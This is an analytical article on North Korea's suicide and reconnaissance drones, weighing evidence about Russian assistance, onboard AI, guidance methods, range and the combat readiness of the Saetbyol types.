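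The JCS remark came at a briefing on 27 March 2025, after North Korea unveiled its first airborne early-warning aircraft, a crewed plane carrying a large radar. Asked about possible Russian help, spokesman Lee Sung-jun said Russia "may have had something to do" with the "internal system and parts". Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft* makes clear that he meant this plane, a refurbished aircraft from the North's existing fleet.

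The error appeared the same day. A Reuters video record is headlined *North Korea's AI suicide drones need further evaluation, South's military says* (2025), but its opening text says the early-warning aircraft needs further evaluation. The AP story on ABC News mixed up the aircraft differently, calling the plane an "early-warning drone" and quoting the spokesman on the new "reconnaissance drone". A day later, Ticong (2025), in *AI Suicide Drones*, applied the Russia quotation directly to the AI drones and their targeting systems.

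The correction is based on news agencies' accounts of the briefing, not on a transcript, but the rest of the spokesman's answer supports it. He called the aircraft "large and heavy" and "quite cumbersome", and thought it would be easy to intercept. That describes a four-engine plane with a radar dome, not a small suicide drone. Sobhan's report identifies the plane as a probable conversion of a Russian-made Il-76 cargo aircraft. The AP also reported him as saying that North Korea was possibly exaggerating the "drone's" capabilities, but this remark was also about the early-warning plane.

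The plane would be useful because North Korea's ground radars have difficulty detecting targets behind mountains, and radar in the air can spot low-flying planes and cruise missiles more easily. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose report Reuters cites, said that one such aircraft would not be enough and that building more would take planes from the country's cargo fleet.

### Many of the drones came before the troops

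North Korea's drone programme was well under way before its alliance with Russia deepened. According to CSIS, Kim announced in January 2021 that designers had completed work on "unmanned striking equipment", although one of CSIS's sources said that year that the large drones were running into difficulties. Satellites had photographed both Saetbyol types by June 2023. The MSMT dates the closer military cooperation from September 2023, when North Korea started sending ammunition to Russia.

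Nakagawa notes in *クルスク派兵によるロシアとの関係強化* (2025) that North Korean television later gave 28 August 2024 as the date Kim decided to send troops, four days after the first publicly reported suicide drone test. The soldiers began to leave in October, so they could not have brought back the designs for the drones tested in August.

Russia could still have provided some help. By the time of the August test, North Korea had been supplying Russia with ammunition for almost a year, and Russia could have provided drone technology as part of the exchange. AFP reported that experts thought the alliance might explain the new attack drones. Russia could also have contributed to later changes, such as the updated Saetbyol-4 of March 2025, though CSIS considers Russia's role in the large drones unclear.

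### Why a familiar shape proves little

The Korea Daily describes the small drones as modelled on two loitering munitions, Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harop. The two X-wing types resemble the Lancet, and the canard type resembles the Harop. The resemblance to the Lancet does not prove that Russia supplied a design. Israel is very unlikely to have supplied one for the canard type, and the United States did not supply the large drones, which look American.

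Designers can copy a drone's shape from photographs, and engineers solving the same problem often arrive at similar ones. The shape reveals little about the engine, electronics or software, which are harder to copy. Bruce Bennett of the RAND Corporation told The Korea Daily that sanctions tend to cover the electronics such drones need, and he questioned how many North Korea could produce.

Investigators usually determine a weapon's origin by taking it apart. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, identified missile debris in Ukraine as North Korean from details such as the bolt pattern around the igniter and Korean lettering on components. It also found recently made foreign parts, which North Korea had bought through third-party distributors, according to the MSMT's 2025 report. So a Russian or Chinese chip inside a Kumsong drone would not prove that either government had sent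 it.

China and Iran are possible sources too. CSIS thinks North Korea, which acquired some of its early drones from China, also wants to learn from Chinese work on large drones. CSIS also mentions speculation that North Korea is interested in Iran's Shahed 171, a copy of the stealthy American RQ-170, but says this remains unconfirmed. Russia's Geran is itself an Iranian design, and China has reportedly supplied components and machine tools for its production, according to Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*.

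## How capable are the drones, and is there evidence of AI on board?

No public evidence confirms that any of the drones Kim inspected carries AI. KCNA's photographs show small suicide drones taking off and explosions at their targets, but not what guided the drones there. CSIS thinks the two large drones are prototypes or pre-production aircraft, and South Korean authorities doubt that the Saetbyol-9 can fight like the American Reaper. Small drones could still be a serious threat without AI if North Korea can build them cheaply in large numbers.

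### Four ways to reach a target

KCNA's reports, as foreign agencies quoted them, do not explain what the AI in the suicide drones is supposed to do. Such a drone can reach its target in four main ways, each leaving less for a person to do:

1. It flies a preset route to coordinates that someone entered before launch. It needs satellite navigation or motion sensors, but it does not have to see the target. If the target has moved, the drone misses.
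2. A person steers it over a video link, using the picture from its camera. The person does all the recognising, and jamming or a hill can cut the link.
3. A person picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it. The software follows one patch of the picture from frame to frame and does not need to know that the patch is a tank. The drone can finish its attack even if the link fails.
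4. The drone searches an area, and its software finds and chooses a target alone. This takes automatic target recognition, software that picks out a target in the camera image without a person doing so. Engineers usually train it on many pictures of vehicles, and the drone needs a computer fast enough to run it in flight.

The term AI fits the last method best. People often use it for target-holding software too, and used loosely, it could even cover an autopilot. A drone can combine methods, for example by flying a preset route to the battlefield before a person takes over. The North Korean camera drones found in South Korea in 2014 already followed preset routes.

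A drone can also find a target on its own by homing in on an enemy radar's signals, which requires no image analysis. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Developing Attack Drone Targeting Cheongung Radar* reports that North Korea may be working on this. In pictures of the August 2024 test, the South Korean lawmaker Yoo Yong-won, a former defence journalist, saw what looked like an internal antenna similar to those on Israel's radar-hunting Harpy and Harop drones. His office thought the square target represented the radar of the Cheongung-II, a South Korean air defence system. But KCNA had blurred the drone in the picture of the attack, and the test would be evidence of homing only if the dummy radar was transmitting.

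### Why photographs cannot settle it

The published pictures usually show a launch, then a drone close to its target, then a large explosion. All four methods can produce those pictures if the target is stationary and the crew knows where it is. A direct hit shows that the guidance worked at least once, but a person may have been guiding the drone. North Korea also chooses which attempts to publish, so outsiders cannot count the misses.

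Other kinds of evidence would narrow the possibilities:

| Evidence | What it could show | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video from the drone, with the operator's screen | Whether a person steered to the end or marked a target and let software take over | Editing or a staged display |
| A moving target | That the drone was not simply flying to fixed coordinates | The crew may have known the target's path |
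| A target whose position the crew does not know | That software found it, if nobody was steering | Outsiders would need proof that the crew did not know |
| Jamming during the test | That the drone did not depend on the jammed radio link | Motion sensors could still take it to a fixed position |
| Recovered wreckage | The camera, the computer and perhaps the software | A fast computer alone does not show what software it ran |

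A combination of evidence would be stronger than any single piece. If a drone hit an unpredictably moving vehicle after its radio link had failed, neither a preset route nor a remote pilot would be likely to explain the hit. A person could still have picked the vehicle before the link failed. None of the accounts of the 2025 tests cited here mentions jamming or a moving or hidden target.

It is unclear whether North Korea has released video. 38 North had found only still images of the small drones by September 2025. The following month, The Korea Daily wrote that North Korea had released "unblurred footage" of drones striking mock-ups of American armoured vehicles for the first time. However, its earlier report on the September test referred to photographs released by KCNA and identified the lack of censoring as the new feature, so "footage" almost certainly meant uncensored photographs.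 These show a drone's shape more clearly than blurred photographs do, but reveal no more about its guidance.

### Do analysts think there is AI on board?

Yoo makes the most specific case for AI. After the September test, he suggested that the Kumsong drones probably have "rudimentary AI" that learns the shapes of targets, citing a precise hit on a model of a Stryker, an American armoured vehicle. Such a simple form of automatic target recognition is possible, but a hit on a motionless model is weak evidence for it, because a remote pilot or a preset route could have achieved the same result.

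Bruce Bennett of RAND told The Korea Daily that it was unclear to what extent people or AI had flown the drones, and that a mixture was "quite possible". Target-holding software would be such a mixture. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University thinks the arsenal is entering an "AI integration phase", but the article gives no technical evidence for this beyond what North Korea has announced and shown.

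CSIS reads KCNA's March claim as a "forward-leaning statement" or a sign of where the programme is heading. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a South Korean specialist who takes the threat very seriously, reached a similar view more than a year after the first AI claim. In *한국의 드론 안보*, a brief from May 2026, he writes that it is unclear whether North Korea has built an advanced autonomous weapon, but that the country is clearly trying to.

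Some publications claim more than their evidence supports. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *The Race for Drone Dominance on the Korean Peninsula* states that North Korea has unveiled suicide drones that use onboard image recognition to steer into artillery without GPS, but it cites no test or component as evidence. KCNA's March claim, as quoted by news agencies, mentioned neither image recognition nor flight without GPS.

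The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm or possible harm from AI. Its entry on the September test, *North Korea Tests AI-Enabled Attack Drones, Orders Rapid AI Development*, classes the event as an "AI hazard", meaning that harm is plausible but has not been reported. The entry adds no evidence of AI on board, because an AI system wrote its reasoning from news articles. For one article, the system wrote that drones used for reconnaissance and attack are AI systems "by definition", which would include even drones that fly preset routes. The page also carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

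Evidence about North Korea's research is just as indirect. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, says the country is determined to build a research and manufacturing base for AI-powered drones. It cites modern machine tools and construction at Panghyon. These help make airframes and engines, but they do not show that North Korea can write target-recognition software. The analysts cited here mention no published North Korean research on recognising vehicles from the air.

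North Korean hackers use AI. The Korea Daily reported that a group believed to be Kimsuky tricked an image generator into producing a fake South Korean military ID for an email attack. Anthropic, an American AI company, has reported that North Koreans used generative AI to get and keep jobs at technology companies. These cases show skill in using online services, but a suicide drone needs a program that runs on a small onboard computer and works without an internet connection, despite vibration and smoke.

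KCNA's claims about the drones call for caution, partly because South Korea has not confirmed North Korea's claim to have tested a hypersonic missile. South Korean authorities have not detected a launch with the sustained speed and irregular gliding typical of such a missile, according to *Pyongyang showcases new weapons, but Seoul questions their readiness*, a JoongAng article by Lee Yu-jung reposted on the blog weirdquery. Radar can check a claim about a missile's speed and path, but it cannot show whether a person or a program steered a small drone into a model tank.

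### How far can the small drones fly, and what can they destroy?

38 North accepts that the small drones appear to fly, since there are many photographs of launches, but considers it impossible to determine their range or payload from the pictures. The images also do not show the damage after an explosion, and at least one target vehicle was clearly made partly of wood. Such a target can test whether a drone can reach it, but reveals little about whether the warhead can pierce armour.

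Some evidence besides KCNA's pictures suggests that North Korea tests its drones with explosives. Army Recognition, a defence news site, reports blast marks at Panghyon associated with attack-drone trials. Such marks can help confirm that explosions took place, but not how far the drones flew or how many missed.

Yang is more confident about range. He says the suicide drones unveiled since 2024 include tactical types that can fly up to 100 km and larger ones that can fly more than 1,000 km. He does not cite a measured flight for either figure, and the Institute for the Study of War had seen no demonstration of a long-range strike drone by mid-2026.

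Foreign drones give an idea of what North Korea's might be able to do. In a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Nah Liang Tuang puts the Russian Lancet at 12 kg with a 3 kg warhead. It is accurate enough to attack vehicles, artillery and radars near the front. North Korea's X-wing drones look similar, but nobody outside the country has published a measured weight for one. Nah is discussing weapons North Korea might copy, and he acknowledges the country is not certain to field them.

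### Are the large drones ready for war?

State television has shown both large drones in flight, but 38 North writes that nothing is known about their flight and guidance systems or the accuracy of the Saetbyol-9's missile. It also warns that the optical windows at the front may have no sensors behind them.

CSIS concluded in 2025 that the drones lack advanced equipment like that of the American aircraft they resemble. It thinks the Saetbyol-4 cannot carry the Global Hawk's reconnaissance and communications equipment, and that the Saetbyol-9 is unlikely to have the Reaper's targeting equipment. CSIS notes in a footnote that the equipment remains to be confirmed, so this is an informed estimate made without inspecting the drones.

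South Korean authorities likewise believe the Saetbyol-9 barely imitates the Reaper's appearance and does not match its combat capability, according to the article weirdquery reposted. Experts cited in the article say much of the Reaper's value comes from its infrared cameras and synthetic aperture radar, which can produce images of the ground through cloud. They add that the Reaper itself is vulnerable to missiles because it is large and slow. A copy with the same shape would share that weakness and might not have its sensors.

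The article also reports that South Korea's defence intelligence headquarters told the office of Kang Dae-sik, an opposition lawmaker, that it had identified Saetbyol-9-type aircraft with a different shape and colouring. The military has also seen continuing changes to the Saetbyol-4, including a longer airframe. These changes suggest that the designs are improving but that North Korea has not settled on a final version. In March 2026, CSIS also judged that neither design was final, describing both types as prototypes or pre-production models still in routine testing.

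Communications may be the harder problem. A large drone flying far from its base needs a reliable link that can send pictures back quickly, and CSIS expects North Korea to struggle to provide one. Army Recognition sees a satellite antenna on some airframes as a sign that North Korea wants to control its drones from several hundred kilometres away. The antenna is useful only with a suitable satellite service, and the photographs cannot show whether North Korea has access to one.

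The weapons are a stronger sign of progress. In an updated Janes account of the November 2025 air force display, Majumdar identifies the eight smaller weapons on each Saetbyol-9 as glide weapons with camera seekers, and the two larger ones as satellite-guided. Yellow rings on the green casings indicate live warheads. Camera seekers may use software that keeps them locked on a target, so the glide weapons could be more autonomous than the aircraft carrying them. However, KCNA has not claimed that these weapons use AI, and a static display does not show that they can hit a target.

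The large drones would not have to match American ones to be useful. CSIS thinks a working Saetbyol-4 flying near the border would give North Korea a much broader and more current picture of the peninsula. The North lacks such a system, so even a modest camera could be a real gain.

### What experts made of the drones shown in October 2026

The October 2026 exhibition raised doubts about North Korea's progress. Newdick and Rogoway considered the tailless stealth drone more of an aspiration, and displaying it does not prove that it can fly or that it is hard to detect on radar. Park Su-chan, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, saw the exhibition as proof of steady preparation for drone warfare but questioned whether the technology was good enough for real operations.

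The simpler drones may matter more. Lee reported low-cost cardboard suicide drones and a demonstration aimed at South Korean guard posts, K9 howitzers and air defences. A drone with preset coordinates could attack a stationary guard post without AI, but hitting a K9, a self-propelled gun that can move after firing, would usually require a live video link or some ability to follow the target.

The exhibition followed a September demonstration in Pocheon at which several South Korean drones crashed. Oh reports that some people had begun to speak of North Korean superiority. He disagrees, and argues that the South would lead if it removed restrictions on its large companies. The comparison is also unfair because it sets South Korea's public failures against the successes that North Korea publishes.

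### Why cheap drones could matter without AI

Yang argues that quantity matters more than accuracy for suicide drones. Using prices from the war in Ukraine, he compares a Shahed drone at about $30,000 with a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million, a ratio of 133 to 1. He also compares a $1,000 first-person-view drone with a $5 million tank, a ratio of 5,000 to 1. If only one drone in ten destroys a tank, the second ratio falls to 500 to 1, which still favours the attacker.

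Defenders can reverse the cost ratio with cheaper weapons. Yang cites a $3,000 interceptor drone that can destroy a $30,000 Shahed. All these prices are for other countries' weapons, and North Korea's costs are unknown.

North Korea has shown how it might launch drones in groups. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reports that four trucks in an October 2025 parade each appeared to carry six canard drones. Together, the trucks could launch 24 drones before reloading. That might be enough to threaten a single radar site or artillery battery, but it is far fewer than the hundreds of long-range drones Yang imagines in a wider attack. In his scenario, drones and rockets use up South Korea's interceptors, and ballistic and cruise missiles then hit air bases and command centres.

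Yang also thinks North Korea could make hundreds of thousands or even millions of suicide drones a year if it follows the lessons of Ukraine. This is a projection, not an estimate of current output. SI Analytics likewise projects a mass-production system for small attack drones. Hong Min, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *North Korea’s Kim oversees drone test, orders AI development* (2025), listed low cost and suitability for mass production among his concerns.

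The army has begun to practise attacks that open with suicide drones. In an infantry and tank exercise that state media reported in March 2026, drones struck first, anti-tank missiles followed, and the tanks broke through last. Yang concludes that drones are taking over artillery's opening role. The exercise was scripted, so it shows what commanders intend but not whether the plan would work under jamming and return fire.

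Drones that spot for artillery would have plenty of South Korean targets near the front. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, estimates that several hundred tanks could come within range of North Korean surveillance and strike systems in the first 72 hours of a major conflict. It argues that in Ukraine, constant reconnaissance matters more than the destructive power of any one drone.

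North Korea may struggle to use drones this way. 38 North notes that the country's artillery and aviation units reportedly did not fight in Ukraine, so they may lack practice in working with drones under fire. Artillery units also need to receive a drone's report before the target moves, and the Institute for the Study of War (2026) judges that North Korea probably lacks the complex targeting infrastructure needed for precision strikes.

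South Korea has its own weakness in detecting small drones, which fly low and can escape radar. Five North Korean drones took it by surprise when they crossed the border in December 2022, and some reached Seoul's airspace, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Since then the South has invested in sound sensors, jammers and lasers. Bremer reports in *South Korea to hold military drill on countering small North Korean drones* that the military practises detecting and intercepting small drones every quarter. Yang still considers the defences limited against many small, low-flying targets, because South Korea designed them mainly for aircraft and ballistic missiles.

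AI would help the drones most against jamming. RSIS recommends giving soldiers and vehicles jammers that break the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can choose its own target or stay locked on one could continue without that link, so defenders would have to shoot it down, catch it in a net or hide from it. 38 North warns against dismissing the programme as a show, because North Korea has repeatedly improved its weapons.
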